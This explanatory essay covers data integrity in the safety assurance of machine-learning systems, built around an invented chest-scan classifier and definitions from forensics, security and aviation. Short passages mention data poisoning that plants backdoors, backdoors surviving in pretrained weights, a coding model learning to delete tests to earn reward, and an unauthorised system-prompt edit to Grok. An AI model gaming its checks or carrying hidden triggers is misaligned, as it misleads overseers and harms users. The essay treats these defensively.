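# Data integrity in the safety assurance of AI systems

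## Why a learned system's safety depends on its data

Safety engineers use "data integrity" broadly, to mean that data are correct, true and unaltered. This wording is from *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for people who build and regulate safety-critical systems. Specialists in forensics and information security usually mean only that nobody has altered the data. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is acceptably safe and organising it so that somebody else can judge it. Data integrity matters to the safety assurance of machine learning because a learned program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. If the examples are wrong, the system can be dangerous even when its code has no faults.

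Engineers met a version of this problem long before they used machine learning, in software that reads large files of facts about the world. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 was descending at night towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between mountain ranges, when air traffic control offered a direct approach to a different runway. The crew accepted, and so had to reprogram the flight management computer at a busy moment. According to Faulkner's *Data Integrity* (2004), they needed a radio beacon named Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R, and they entered R. The computer showed twelve other beacons under that letter, but not Rozo. The aircraft turned left towards Romeo, a beacon about 150 nautical miles from Rozo with the same letter and radio frequency. The crew noticed and began to correct the turn, but the aircraft hit high ground. Four of the 163 people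 on board survived.

Faulkner ranks the duplicate identifier first among many causes. His doctoral thesis set out to show that engineers neglect data, so the ranking deserves some caution, and the late change of runway and the crew's workload plainly mattered too. It is harder to dispute that one beacon was missing from the display and that too many others shared a letter. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone tampered with the file.

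Engineers could at least specify and review the flight computer's program separately from its beacons, but a learned system has little such separation between its program and its data.

### How a model learns, and from which data

In supervised learning, developers start with *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is a label, the answer the developers want for that input. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as finding a function *h* that approximates an unknown function *f*, which is assumed to have produced the labels. A computer represents an image as a list of pixel values (over six million for one frame of high-definition video), and people typically assign the labels by hand.

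The function *h* is a formula with adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. Training software feeds in an input, compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole set, usually many times. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the labelled answer. If training raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51. The developers' real goal is generalisation, which means good answers on inputs that were not in the set. A language model's initial training works the same way, with a passage of text as the input and the next word as the label.

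In an invented example used from here on, a company builds a classifier that marks chest scans for urgent review. It trains the model on 200,000 labelled scans, 150,000 from three hospitals and 50,000 bought from a supplier. A separate team then checks the model on 10,000 other scans.

The 200,000 scans are the training data. The developers also keep some scans aside as test data, to see how the model is coming along. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a plain-language guide from the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compares testing on the training data to handing a student the exam paper together with the answers. Even a separate test set wears out, though, because developers who test, adjust and test again slowly fit the model to it. Hence the 10,000 scans in the hands of the separate team, which are verification data. The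 Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), in its assurance objectives for autonomous systems, draws the line by who uses the data: training and test data belong to the development team, and verification data serve for assurance independent of that team. The Club allows the verification set to overlap with the others. In the example it does not, since a model can do well on a scan simply because it has met that scan before. (Names vary. Paterson and colleagues write "development data" and "internal test data" for the first two kinds.)

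Input data are what the model receives once it is in use, such as each new scan from a hospital's machine or, for a language model, the user's prompts and any documents the system retrieves. Nobody can inspect these data in advance.

### Training data as an implicit specification

Conventional safety-related software starts from written requirements. Under DO-178C, the main aircraft software standard, a high-level requirement states what the software must do, and engineers break it down into low-level requirements that specify how to program it, often in pseudo-code or formulae. A reviewer can check each level against the one above it.

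Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that a learned system's training data take the place of its low-level requirements. The company in the example can write "mark a scan as urgent if it shows a collapsed lung", but the next level of requirements would have to describe which patterns of pixels amount to a collapsed lung, and no such document exists. Any description the company has is spread across 200,000 labelled scans. The Safety-Critical Systems Club likewise concludes in its objectives that training data encode the requirements only implicitly, so developers and other stakeholders cannot review those requirements directly.

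At one minute per scan, one radiologist could check all 200,000 scans in about 3,300 hours, or roughly two working years, which is expensive but possible. This would check each label but would not show the radiologist the rule the model learns, because the training process extracts that rule from the labelled scans. If one hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, the model may learn to recognise that scanner even if every label is right.

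Data can also contain contradictions that are hard to find. Banks and Ashmore imagine a medium-sized unmanned aircraft whose model classifies sensor readings as "in air", "on approach", "landing" or "landed". In a very smooth landing in wet conditions, the accelerometers might barely register the touchdown, while stray reflections make the laser altimeter read high. The readings would then resemble those from flight but be labelled "landing". A reviewer would probably notice two clauses that conflict like this in a written specification, but probably not two rows in a large data set, where finding them takes statistical analysis. Fixing the problem may even mean redesigning the aircraft to add a sensor that can tell the two cases apart.

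According to Banks and Ashmore, if engineers could write down the missing level and detail the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related job. People use machine learning where they can recognise the right answer but can't state the rule.

The comparison with a specification has limits. The learning algorithm and the structure of the model also shape behaviour, as Banks and Ashmore acknowledge, so two teams could train on the same scans and end up with models that give different results for a difficult one. Dstl is more careful and says only that training data "partially" express requirements. Developers also still write high-level requirements. Paterson and colleagues, for instance, require the detector in their driving example to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames where one is within 80 metres of the car. But an engineer has to test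 a detector on labelled frames to check whether it meets that figure, so the check also depends on data.

### Three ways for the scans to go wrong

A radiologist at one of the hospitals overlooks a small tumour and labels the scan "routine". The file is never altered afterwards, but its label is wrong. Suppose the model, having learned from other scans, gives this one a 0.9 probability of being urgent. It therefore gives "routine" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and training adjusts the parameters to make the model less confident in the correct answer. One such label among 200,000 will rarely matter, but a consistent difference in labelling is far worse. If the supplier's staff use "urgent" for scans that a doctor should read the same day, and the hospitals use it for scans to be read within the hour, a quarter of the training set follows a different rule from the rest. The Safety-Critical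 Systems Club warns of this accidental flaw in data from outside, where two organisations use a common word differently. Dstl suggests having several people label the same images and comparing their answers, which costs more and does not always settle the matter. The Club gives the example of a person walking beside a bicycle, whom one labeller calls a pedestrian and another a cyclist.

The second failure begins with good data. The company checks and accepts the scans, then keeps that version as its baseline for comparison with all later versions. Later, a faulty conversion script shifts a column of labels down by one row, or an intruder deliberately edits a few hundred scans, which is called data poisoning. Dstl points out that an attacker needs to change only a small amount of data to plant a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. If the company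 notices the change, it can restore the baseline. Restoring the baseline would not have corrected the overlooked tumour, because the baseline contained the same mistake.

Now suppose that none of the three hospitals treats children and that the supplier's scans also come from adults. Every label is correct and every file matches the baseline, but the data are not representative, meaning they do not cover the conditions of intended use in suitable proportions. The model will still give an answer for a child's scan, although it was trained on no scans of children. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, part of its guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, calls for training data that cover all the operating scenarios in the system's defined environment. Inspecting the scans one at a time will not reveal this fault, because no single scan contains it. The 10,000 verification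 scans will not reveal it either if they come from the same hospitals.

### Assurance cases

Anyone who claims that these data are fit for a medical device must therefore provide evidence on each count, and proof that the files are unchanged does not show that every patient group is represented. Safety engineers set out such obligations in an assurance case, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines as a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Paterson and colleagues note that regulations and standards in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

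An assurance case starts from a claim, such as "the classifier is acceptably safe for adult patients at these three hospitals". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support each one. The claim includes the setting because a classifier that is safe for adults may be unsafe for children.

Goal Structuring Notation is a way of drawing all this as a diagram. Claims appear as goals, in rectangles, and references to evidence appear as solutions, in circles. Further shapes hold the context, the assumptions and the strategy, which is the reasoning that leads from a goal to the goals beneath it. A very small piece of the chest-scan case, written out as text, might run:

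- **Goal G1:** The training scans are unaltered since acceptance.
- **Goal G2 (supports G1):** Every scan file matches its hash from the day of acceptance.
- **Solution Sn1 (supports G2):** Hash comparison log.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club states in the standard that drawing the diagram proves nothing. The diagram lets a reader see what the author is relying on and challenge it. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Dstl tells developers to look for evidence against their own system, and adds that those who find none have probably not looked hard enough. A reader who knows roughly what a hash is can quickly think of one defeater for the three lines above.

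### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value, but changing one pixel of a scan changes about half of the bits. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same value as a given one. If a company records each scan's hash on the day it accepts the scan and recalculates it a year later, a match is very strong evidence that the file has not changed.

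The Safety-Critical Systems Club mentions checksums as a way to confirm that data from an outside party are authentic. A simple checksum is good at catching accidental damage, but an attacker can often construct a different file with the same checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a cryptographic hash.

An intruder who can edit a scan in the company's storage may also be able to edit the list of recorded hashes, and the comparison log will then show a perfect match despite the tampering. A digital signature largely solves this problem. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer's computer calculates a signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

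If each hospital signs the list of hashes for its own scans before delivery, the intruder can still change a scan and its hash, but the hospital's signature will not match the altered list. This protection fails if the intruder steals the hospital's private key or tricks the company into checking against the wrong public key. Signing also protects only against later changes, so the signature on a list that includes the scan with the overlooked tumour will still pass every check.

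## What data integrity means in forensics, security, aviation and safety engineering

The hospital's signed list labels the scan with the overlooked tumour "routine". A forensic examiner would say that this scan has integrity, but a safety engineer would say that it does not. Faulkner calls "data integrity" an overloaded term. This ambiguity can do harm, because a regulator can mistake a company's proof of integrity in the forensic sense for proof of integrity in the safety engineering sense.

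### Forensics

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes guidance for examiners who copy and analyse data from computers and other devices. SWGDE's *Data Integrity Within Computer Forensics* (2006) does not formally define data integrity, but its procedure makes the meaning clear enough. The examiner hashes the original while copying it, hashes the copy before analysis, and can hash the copy again afterwards. Matching hashes show that the copy is a "true and accurate representation of the original evidence".

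"True" in that phrase means true to the original drive. If the drive holds forged invoices, the copy must hold the same forgeries, because the court needs to see them. Reading a file doesn't change its contents, so SWGDE is wrong to claim that accessing a file changes its hash. Accessing a file can change the hash of the whole drive, however, because the operating system may record when someone opened the file.

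ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), usually cited as ISO/IEC 27037, likewise does not define integrity itself and relies on the vocabulary of other standards. It does define two ways of losing integrity. Spoliation means making or allowing a change that lowers the value of the evidence. Tampering means doing so deliberately, so spoliation also covers accidental changes.

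### Security

Most security definitions of data integrity allow legitimate changes. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects four definitions of *data integrity*. Three concern only data altered "in an unauthorized manner", while the fourth covers data "changed, destroyed, or lost in an unauthorized or accidental manner". The glossary attributes both the narrower and the broader scope to the same document, a 2015 glossary for US national security systems, so a writer can cite that document for either one.

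The choice matters when a conversion script shifts a column of labels down by one row. The change is accidental, but it is hard to call it unauthorised because the employee who ran the script had permission to do so.

ISA-99, a 2007 standard for the security of industrial control systems, uses the wider wording and adds a note that the term concerns the constancy of data values and confidence in them, not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source. Readings from a pressure gauge stuck at 40 bar can therefore have integrity even if the actual pressure is different. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces the note.

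Some security definitions of integrity include accuracy. Sandhu and Jajodia (1990) reported that database authors used "integrity" to mean accuracy or validity, while security researchers generally treated accuracy as one component of integrity. ISO 27001:2013, a standard for managing information security, defines integrity as the property of "protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets", as quoted by the Safety-Critical Systems Club. It is unclear whether data that were inaccurate on arrival meet this definition, since they had no accuracy to protect.

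### Aviation and safety engineering

Aeronautical data have to change as runways close and beacons move, so two aviation definitions judge integrity against the latest approved version. The Safety-Critical Systems Club quotes both in the glossary of its data safety guidance. DO-200A, a 1998 standard from the American body RTCA, defines integrity as the assurance that a stored data element has not been corrupted or altered since its original entry or "latest authorised amendment". Regulation (EU) 73/2010, on the quality of aeronautical data, has a similar definition, but it makes integrity a degree of assurance and starts from the data's origination rather than its entry.

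Regulation (EU) 1207/2011, on aircraft surveillance, has an unusual definition of integrity: the degree of undetected non-conformity, at system level, between a data item's input value and its output value. If an aircraft transmits an altitude of 10,000 metres and the controller's screen shows 9,000, the error counts only if the system fails to flag the value as faulty. Read literally, the definition makes higher integrity worse, because it measures undetected errors.

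Warnings also matter in navigation, where a pilot can usually cope better with a missing position than with a false one. One definition in NIST's *integrity* entry, written for positioning services, is a measure of how far users can trust the information to be correct, and it includes timely warnings when they should not use it.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines data integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered", which requires more than that the data stay unchanged. The Club does not explain in its glossary how "correct" differs from "true", and in practice both mean that the data agree with the facts they record. Faulkner goes further and defines data integrity as "a measure of data quality", meaning confidence that the data will have the properties that safety requires.

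| Definition | Constancy or truth | Yes-or-no or degree | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWGDE | Constancy | Yes-or-no | Any |
| NIST, narrower wording | Constancy | Yes-or-no | Unauthorised |
| NIST, wider wording, and ISA-99 | Constancy | Yes-or-no | Unauthorised or accidental |
| ISO 27001:2013 | Protection of accuracy | Not stated | Not stated |
| DO-200A | Constancy | Yes-or-no, as worded | Any except authorised amendments |
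| Regulation (EU) 73/2010 | Constancy | Degree | Any except authorised amendments |
| Regulation (EU) 1207/2011 | Constancy from input to output | Degree | Any that the system fails to detect |
| Safety-Critical Systems Club | Both | Yes-or-no | Any |
| Faulkner | Quality, including truth | Degree | Any that lowers quality |

### Comparing the definitions

Data can be checked for constancy against an earlier copy and for truth against the world. David Clark and David Wilson, who developed an influential model of integrity for business systems, required both. In a paper for a 1989 NIST workshop, they called data internally consistent if every modification took place in a controlled way, and externally consistent if the data match the real situation they describe. In the case of the overlooked tumour, the data are internally but not externally consistent. Comparing hashes would not reveal the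 error, so someone has to examine the lung. Clark and Wilson concluded that integrity controls can never sit wholly inside the computer.

Data can also become wrong without being changed. Robert Courtney and Willis Ware drafted a definition for the same workshop under which data have integrity if they meet a prior expectation of quality. Sandhu (1993) points out in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* that data can fail this test by going out of date, whereas under definitions based on modification they lose integrity only if somebody changes them. For example, if a hospital tightens its rule for "urgent" scans, some of its old labels become wrong.

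Courtney and Ware treated quality as a continuous quantity and integrity as meeting a threshold of quality. Several participants objected that integrity should also be a matter of degree. Sandhu later argued that the difference is not fundamental, since both sides measure the distance from a perfect state and one side then sets a limit. If 1,000 of the 200,000 labels are wrong, one engineer can report an error rate of 0.5% and another can report that the set passes a limit of 1%. Sandhu seems right about accidental errors like these. A low error rate is less reassuring when the errors are deliberate, because an attacker chooses which files to change.

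Thomas Berson's group at the NIST workshop tried to put the whole matter into a formula. For each of *n* attributes of the data, take the expected quality *e*, the measured quality *q* and a confidence factor *c*. The acceptability of the data is then

A = Σ cᵢ, summed over every attribute *i* for which qᵢ ≥ eᵢ.

Suppose the company scores its scans on correctness, absence of alteration and coverage of patient groups, with a confidence of 0.9 for each. A set that passes on all three scores 2.7. A set with no children in it scores 1.8, and so does a set with bad labels. The total doesn't show which attribute failed, so it is a poor basis for a safety claim.

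None of the definitions in the table is limited to malicious change. Even the narrowest cover all unauthorised change, whether by an intruder or a curious trainee. Sandhu and Jajodia broadened the definition by writing "improper" where others wrote "unauthorised". Sandhu's reason is that most integrity problems seem to come from well-meaning people who are authorised to do what they do. The drawback is that each organisation must decide for itself what "improper" means.

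### Accuracy, completeness and other neighbours

The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists integrity as one of 24 data properties, which are not always clearly distinct. The list defines accurate data as having "sufficient detail" for their intended use, but the glossary in the same volume defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true one. A report that gives a 30 mm tumour as 21.4 mm could meet the first definition because it is detailed, but it fails the second because it is wrong. The glossary's definition is the usual one, and it overlaps with "correct".

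Completeness means that nothing is missing. Traceability means that the data can be linked back to their source. This helps to investigate errors, but traceable data can still be wrong. For example, the company can trace a wrong label to the radiologist who overlooked the tumour. Fidelity, which the Club also calls representation, is how well the data match the real thing they model. A low-resolution scanner can produce an unaltered, correctly labelled file that has low fidelity.

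Of the concepts related to integrity, authenticity is the most easily confused with it. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Digital Images and Digital Video*, from a working group on forensic imaging, gives the example of a photograph of a gun on a table. Somebody who was at the scene can authenticate the photograph by confirming what it shows, which a hash can't do. Under SWGDE's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery*, authentication can also mean establishing where an image came from, which is closer to what a digital signature does. In security, many of the definitions in NIST's *integrity* entry explicitly include authenticity.

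### Hard cases

A label that was wrong from the start has integrity under most definitions that require data to stay unchanged, but the result can depend on the point from which changes are counted. Suppose a scan is labelled "routine" when it should be "urgent", either because the radiologist misread it or because a clerk mistyped the radiologist's report. An old US government definition, which survives in NIST's glossary and the ATIS Telecom Glossary, requires computerised data to match the source documents, so it excludes the clerk's error but not the radiologist's. DO-200A counts changes from data entry, so it excludes neither. Regulation 73/2010 counts them from origination, so the clerk's error might count as an alteration. Only a definition that requires data to be true excludes both errors. If the patient sues, however, the hospital must preserve the record as it stood, so the copy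 for the court must still say "routine", while the copy used for training needs to be corrected to "urgent".

Now suppose the company's data manager, with full permission, relabels 4,000 urgent scans as "routine" to reduce false alarms. Under NIST's narrower wording, the data still have integrity. Under DO-200A, the edit is the latest authorised amendment, and later checks would protect the bad labels from change. A forensic comparison would show that the files had changed, but not whether the change made them worse. The edit violates integrity only under definitions that include truth or quality, or that forbid improper change. Sandhu describes a related problem, in which a mistake in the list of permissions makes harmful edits authorised.

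Lossless re-encoding raises a different problem. When the company converts its scans to a new file format that keeps every pixel value, every file hash still changes. The conversion breaks integrity if integrity is a property of the file, but not if it is a property of the values, as the wording of Regulation 73/2010 suggests. Forensic guidance can support either reading, because the two files are not identical, but ISO/IEC 27037 counts a change as spoliation only if it lowers the value of the evidence. SWGIT's practical answer is to treat the processed copy as a new file whose integrity somebody must also maintain. A conversion described as lossless can also keep every pixel but drop the header field that records which way the patient was facing.

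Removing duplicates may change how the model behaves, even though the company authorised the step, one copy of every scan remains and no record has become false. Training lowers the average loss over the whole set, so a scan that appears twice counts twice. If one hospital sent each of its 5,000 emergency scans twice, they make up 5% of the 200,000 scans before the company removes the second copies and 2.6% of the 195,000 left afterwards. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how common emergencies are where the model will be used.

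Selective deletion is the most troublesome case. Suppose somebody deletes 3,000 urgent scans showing pacemakers but leaves the routine ones. Each remaining scan is genuine, with a correct label and a matching hash, so a check of only the remaining files will find nothing wrong. But a model trained on them may learn that a pacemaker means "routine". Sandhu and Jajodia anticipated this by counting insertion and deletion as modification, and SWGDE requires imagery to be "complete and unaltered". Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's definition, the deletion is a loss of integrity if "the data" means the whole collection, but not if it means each scan. For training data it has to mean both, because a model learns from the collection.

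### How broad should the term be?

If the supplier had left out the same 3,000 scans before delivery, the effect on the model would be identical, but nobody could detect the omission by comparing the data with the delivered set. Some people therefore want "integrity" to cover everything that makes data fit for use.

Participants in the 1989 NIST workshop agreed that the old definition of data integrity, based on source documents, was too narrow, partly because computers produce a great deal of data by processing other data. They could not agree on a replacement. Stewart Kowalski held that data are simply correct or incorrect and that integrity is a property of systems. Kurt Meiser wanted data to match what the system had received before. Sig Porter advised against settling on one definition at that time and thought it more important to understand how the existing ones differ.

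An advantage of a narrow definition is that people can check data against it without knowing anything about the subject. A storage team can show that a scan is unchanged even if nobody on the team can read scans. Sandhu objects that defining integrity as the prevention of unauthorised change shrinks the problem to fit one kind of tool, access control. This objection matters for safety because protecting a wrong label from change does not help a patient whose tumour was missed.

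It is harder to decide whether integrity includes representativeness than whether it includes correctness. Courtney and Ware's definition can include representativeness, because a buyer of training data may reasonably expect the data to cover the patients the model will serve. The missing pacemaker scans also support including it, because it seems arbitrary to count a gap against integrity only if somebody made it after delivery.

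One argument against including representativeness in integrity is that it depends on the intended use, while the truth of a label does not. If it were included, the company's adult scans would lose integrity when the company signed a contract with a children's hospital, even though no scan or label had changed. In her position paper for the NIST workshop, Eva Sparr similarly distinguished validity, which is correspondence with reality, from relevance to the user's problem, and noted that data can be valid without being relevant.

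The Safety-Critical Systems Club also lists fidelity/representation apart from integrity, but this only partly supports the separation. The Club defines fidelity/representation by how well data map to a real-world entity, which describes the problem with a blurred scan better than the problem with a dataset that is missing a group of patients.

It is still better to keep representativeness separate from integrity. Representativeness needs different evidence, such as a comparison with the patient population, and restoring an earlier version of the data cannot fix a lack of it.

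### From evidence to training data

A forensic examiner wants data to stay identical to a single original, whereas developers of a learned system expect to change their data. The University of York includes preprocessing and augmentation (making extra examples, often by altering existing ones) among the ordinary activities of preparing training data. *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, a standard published in Britain by BSI, covers data preparation and labelling as part of quality.

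Suppose the company drops 6,000 blurred scans, corrects 900 labels and adds 40,000 slightly rotated copies. The dataset now has 234,000 files, and its hash will not match that of anything the hospitals or the supplier sent. By the examiner's standard this is wholesale alteration, although the changes may well have improved the data.

Clark and Wilson's model suits this situation better than the forensic one. It begins with a check that the data are in a valid state, S₀. After that, only certified procedures may change the data, and each must turn any valid state into another valid state. If the company applies procedures T₁ to Tₖ in order, the result Tₖ(…T₁(S₀)…) is therefore valid too. NIST's workshop report gives the example of accounting, where the initial check is balancing the books.

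Scans can't be checked the way accounts can, by seeing whether the books balance. They are in a valid state if the labels are right and the collection suits its purpose, which nobody can reduce to a calculation. Certifying the procedures is also difficult, because a procedure can be sound for one task and wrong for another. For example, mirroring is a sound way to produce more photographs of cats, but it moves the heart in a chest scan to the other side and makes a label such as "left lung collapsed" false.

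The forensic rule that every action must be recorded can carry over to training data. A workable definition of "unaltered" is that only authorised and recorded steps have changed the data since a stated baseline. This resembles DO-200A's allowance for authorised amendments, but adds the requirement to record them. Every file within version 7 of the scans must stay identical, as a forensic examiner would demand, and the recorded steps must account for every difference between version 7 and version 8. The company also needs to keep the files as they arrived, because if the 6,000 "blurred" scans turn out to have come mostly from one hospital's sickest patients, it cannot recover them from the cleaned set.

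## The artefacts that define a model and what is required of them

A data artefact is any item or collection of data that helps to train, test, define or operate a model. The scans, their labels, the script that resizes the scans before training and the finished model's parameters are all data artefacts. If somebody changes the script, the company could end up with a different model even if it keeps every scan exactly as the hospitals sent it. In an edition of its data safety guidance that predates version 4.0, the SCSC (the Safety-Critical Systems Club) even lists software as a category of data. It advises engineers to keep the list of artefacts short by describing them at the highest level that suits the system. For example, they might list "patient data" and separate out "blood group" only where they need that detail. For a learned model, "training data" is too broad, because an image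 and its label can be wrong in different ways.

### An inventory

Raw data are correct if each file comes from the patient, scanner and date given in its description. They are unaltered if they match the files that left the hospital. Default values are a common source of error. Many systems enter 0 in any field left blank, so a model that also takes the patient's age as input will treat an adult whose age is missing as a newborn.

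A label is correct if it agrees with what the scan shows, and labelling instructions are correct if they define "urgent" the way the hospitals will use it. Both must also stay unaltered, though this is easy to overlook for the instructions. Suppose the company's staff have labelled 80,000 scans when it edits the instructions to count even a slightly collapsed lung as urgent. The existing labels are unchanged, but they follow the old definition. Recording the version of the instructions beside each label would at least reveal the mismatch.

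Preprocessing code turns raw files into the form the training software needs, for instance by shrinking images or filling in missing values. The code is correct if it does this properly for every file, including unusual ones, and unaltered if it is still the version the company tested. Even if nobody edits the code, its effect can change when a shared software library is updated. If the update makes the code shrink images more crudely, the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung may vanish from the training set.

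Another file lists which scans are for training and which are for testing. For medical images, the split is correct only if no patient appears in both sets, and unaltered only if no scan later moves between them without a record. If the company splits by scan instead of by patient, setting aside a random 10% of scans for testing, a patient with two scans has a 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 18% chance of appearing in both sets. The model can then score well by recognising that patient's ribs.

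Developers who can't collect enough real data often generate synthetic data with a simulator. A simulator is correct if it behaves like the real world in the respects that matter to the task. A car trained on simulated roads where tyres always grip will brake too late in the rain. A simulator is unaltered if its code, settings and random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) match the recorded ones. The synthetic data it produced need the same protection as any other files. The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, but warns that maintaining two is expensive and that comparing their results may be hard.

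In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that measures success. For language models the reward often comes from a grader, a person, program or other model that scores answers. Rewards are correct if the highest scores go to the behaviour the developers want. They are unaltered if the scoring rule, and the version of any model that applies it, stay fixed between recorded changes. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to delete the tests. The Club treats a reward that the simulator miscalculates as a fault in the training environment, and a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour as a fault in the requirements.

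Instead of training a large model from scratch, most companies download pretrained weights, the parameters of a model that somebody else has trained, and train them further on their own data. No single weight records a fact, so the weights are "correct" only if the file is the model its supplier described and that model behaves acceptably. It is much easier to establish that the weights are "unaltered", because the company can compare the file's hash with the supplier's. But if the supplier's model already had a backdoor, the hashes will still match, and the backdoor may survive the further training.

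A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model receives before each user's message. It is correct if it expresses the operator's policy and unaltered if the deployed text matches the approved text. A single edit can change the model's behaviour for every user at once, without any training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt.

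Verification data must be correctly labelled, protected from change and withheld from the developers. If 2% of the labels on the 10,000 verification scans are wrong, a perfect model would score 98%, while a model that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes would score 100%. This is a real risk if the same radiologists labelled the training scans.

### Four objectives for data

The January 2022 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* sets four objectives for data, numbered COM1-1 to COM1-4.

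Objective COM1-1 is that developers acquire and control data appropriately. For acquisition, the Club's ideal is that they document a process that accounts for conditions such as the weather, formally manage any changes to it, and prove that the collection software works. Control means configuration management, which is identifying each version of the data and protecting it from accidental or unauthorised change. Standard tools will probably do, though they may not be ideal for very large or fast-changing data sets. A system that keeps learning in service may need a further safeguard, such as learning only from inputs sufficiently similar to those it has met before. Each accepted input can then gradually widen the range of what the system will accept next, which a patient attacker could exploit.

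COM1-2 requires that preprocessing introduce no errors. Preprocessing code is usually ordinary software, so the usual methods of software assurance apply. The Club also borrows aviation's distinction between tools that can introduce an error into the finished product and tools that can only fail to detect one. Preprocessing code can introduce errors, so it needs stronger evidence. The objective covers only the preparation of training data, and the Club deals with preprocessing in service under system architecture, so somebody has to check that the two match. If the hospital's software shrinks scans differently from the company's script, the model will receive images unlike those it learned from, even though each program works as designed.

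Under COM1-3, the data should capture the behaviour that the model needs. Developers cannot identify the requirements directly from the data, so they have to argue why the chosen data set suits the task. The Club suggests they begin by plotting how each feature varies, calculating how pairs of features relate, and picking out typical, unusual and rare examples for experts to discuss. Data from outside the task can also be relevant. For example, a model that only has to recognise British road signs may become more robust if it also trains on signs from the rest of the world. Where developers start from a pretrained network, the assurance argument should cover that network, including the possibility that it contains a backdoor.

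COM1-4 is protection against distribution shift, which means that inputs in use differ meaningfully from those in development. A new scanner changes the inputs, while a new hospital rule for "urgent" changes the right answer for the same input. Any detector has to trade false alarms against missed shifts. The Club warns against simply comparing the statistics of the development and in-use data. A difference can be harmless, since developers may have added rare cases on purpose, and the statistics can match even when the data is wrong. For example, if a car's steering angles are spread evenly around zero, swapping left and right leaves the statistics the same but makes every value wrong.

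The Club says the case for its objectives is still much stronger in theory than in practice, and it does not yet consider them proven through use.

### Six principles for data safety

The Safety-Critical Systems Club published version 4.0 of its *Data Safety Guidance* in February 2026. It covers data in any safety-related system, learned or not. The first five principles adapt a set that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly wrote for software in 2013, and the sixth is new. Put briefly, engineers must:

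1. define safety requirements for the data, based on what the data contribute to hazards;
2. keep the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail;
3. satisfy the requirements;
4. find and mitigate hazards that arise from the way the system uses its data;
5. match their confidence in the evidence to the data's contribution to risk;
6. uphold all of this through every change, reuse, redeployment and repurposing.

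Principle 4 overlaps with Principle 1, but it also covers cases where the data are correct. The Club's example is a ship's navigation display, on which a correctly charted rock can disappear when the crew zoom out. The principle also requires engineers to look for unintended behaviour caused by malicious, hidden or absent data.

Principle 2 is the hardest to apply to a learned model, because the training examples take the place of the detailed requirements. The Club does not insist on a strict hierarchy of requirements, but it asks engineers to trace them from each level of the design to the next. For the classifier, engineers can trace the requirements only as far as the 200,000 scans. Principle 6 suits a learned model better, because under it the company must review the evidence again before selling the classifier to a children's hospital.

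Principle 3 lets engineers either show that data have the necessary properties before the system uses them or give the system adequate defences against data that lack them. They must identify and justify any requirement that they meet only partly or not at all, so a company can conform to the guidance without meeting every requirement. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another standard makes it compulsory. "SHALL" marks what somebody must do to claim conformance.

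### A DSAL for the supplier's scans

Under Principle 5, the amount of rigour depends on the data safety assurance level, or DSAL, which runs from 0 to 4. A DSAL is not a probability of failure. It indicates how rigorous the argument about the data has to be. Version 4.0 keeps the detailed method in SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026), and the Club describes the overall process as substantially the same as before. The earlier SCSC edition combines a rating for likelihood with the severity of the possible harm, which runs from minor to catastrophic. Each number in the table is the resulting DSAL:

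| Likelihood | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Engineers rate likelihood on five characteristics: how directly a data error leads to an accident, how much the system depends on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect and correct errors. They then take the lowest of the ratings that apply.

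Wrong labels in the supplier's 50,000 scans could cause the classifier to mark emergencies as routine. Directness is medium because radiologists still read every scan eventually, so an error harms patients through delay. Dependence is medium because the hospitals rely on these scans only through a model that was also trained on 150,000 others. Prevention doesn't apply, since only safeguards already in place count and the company has no preventive ones. Detection is medium because the separate team has 10,000 verification scans. Correction is medium because the company can drop the supplier's scans and retrain the model, but not quickly. The likelihood is therefore medium.

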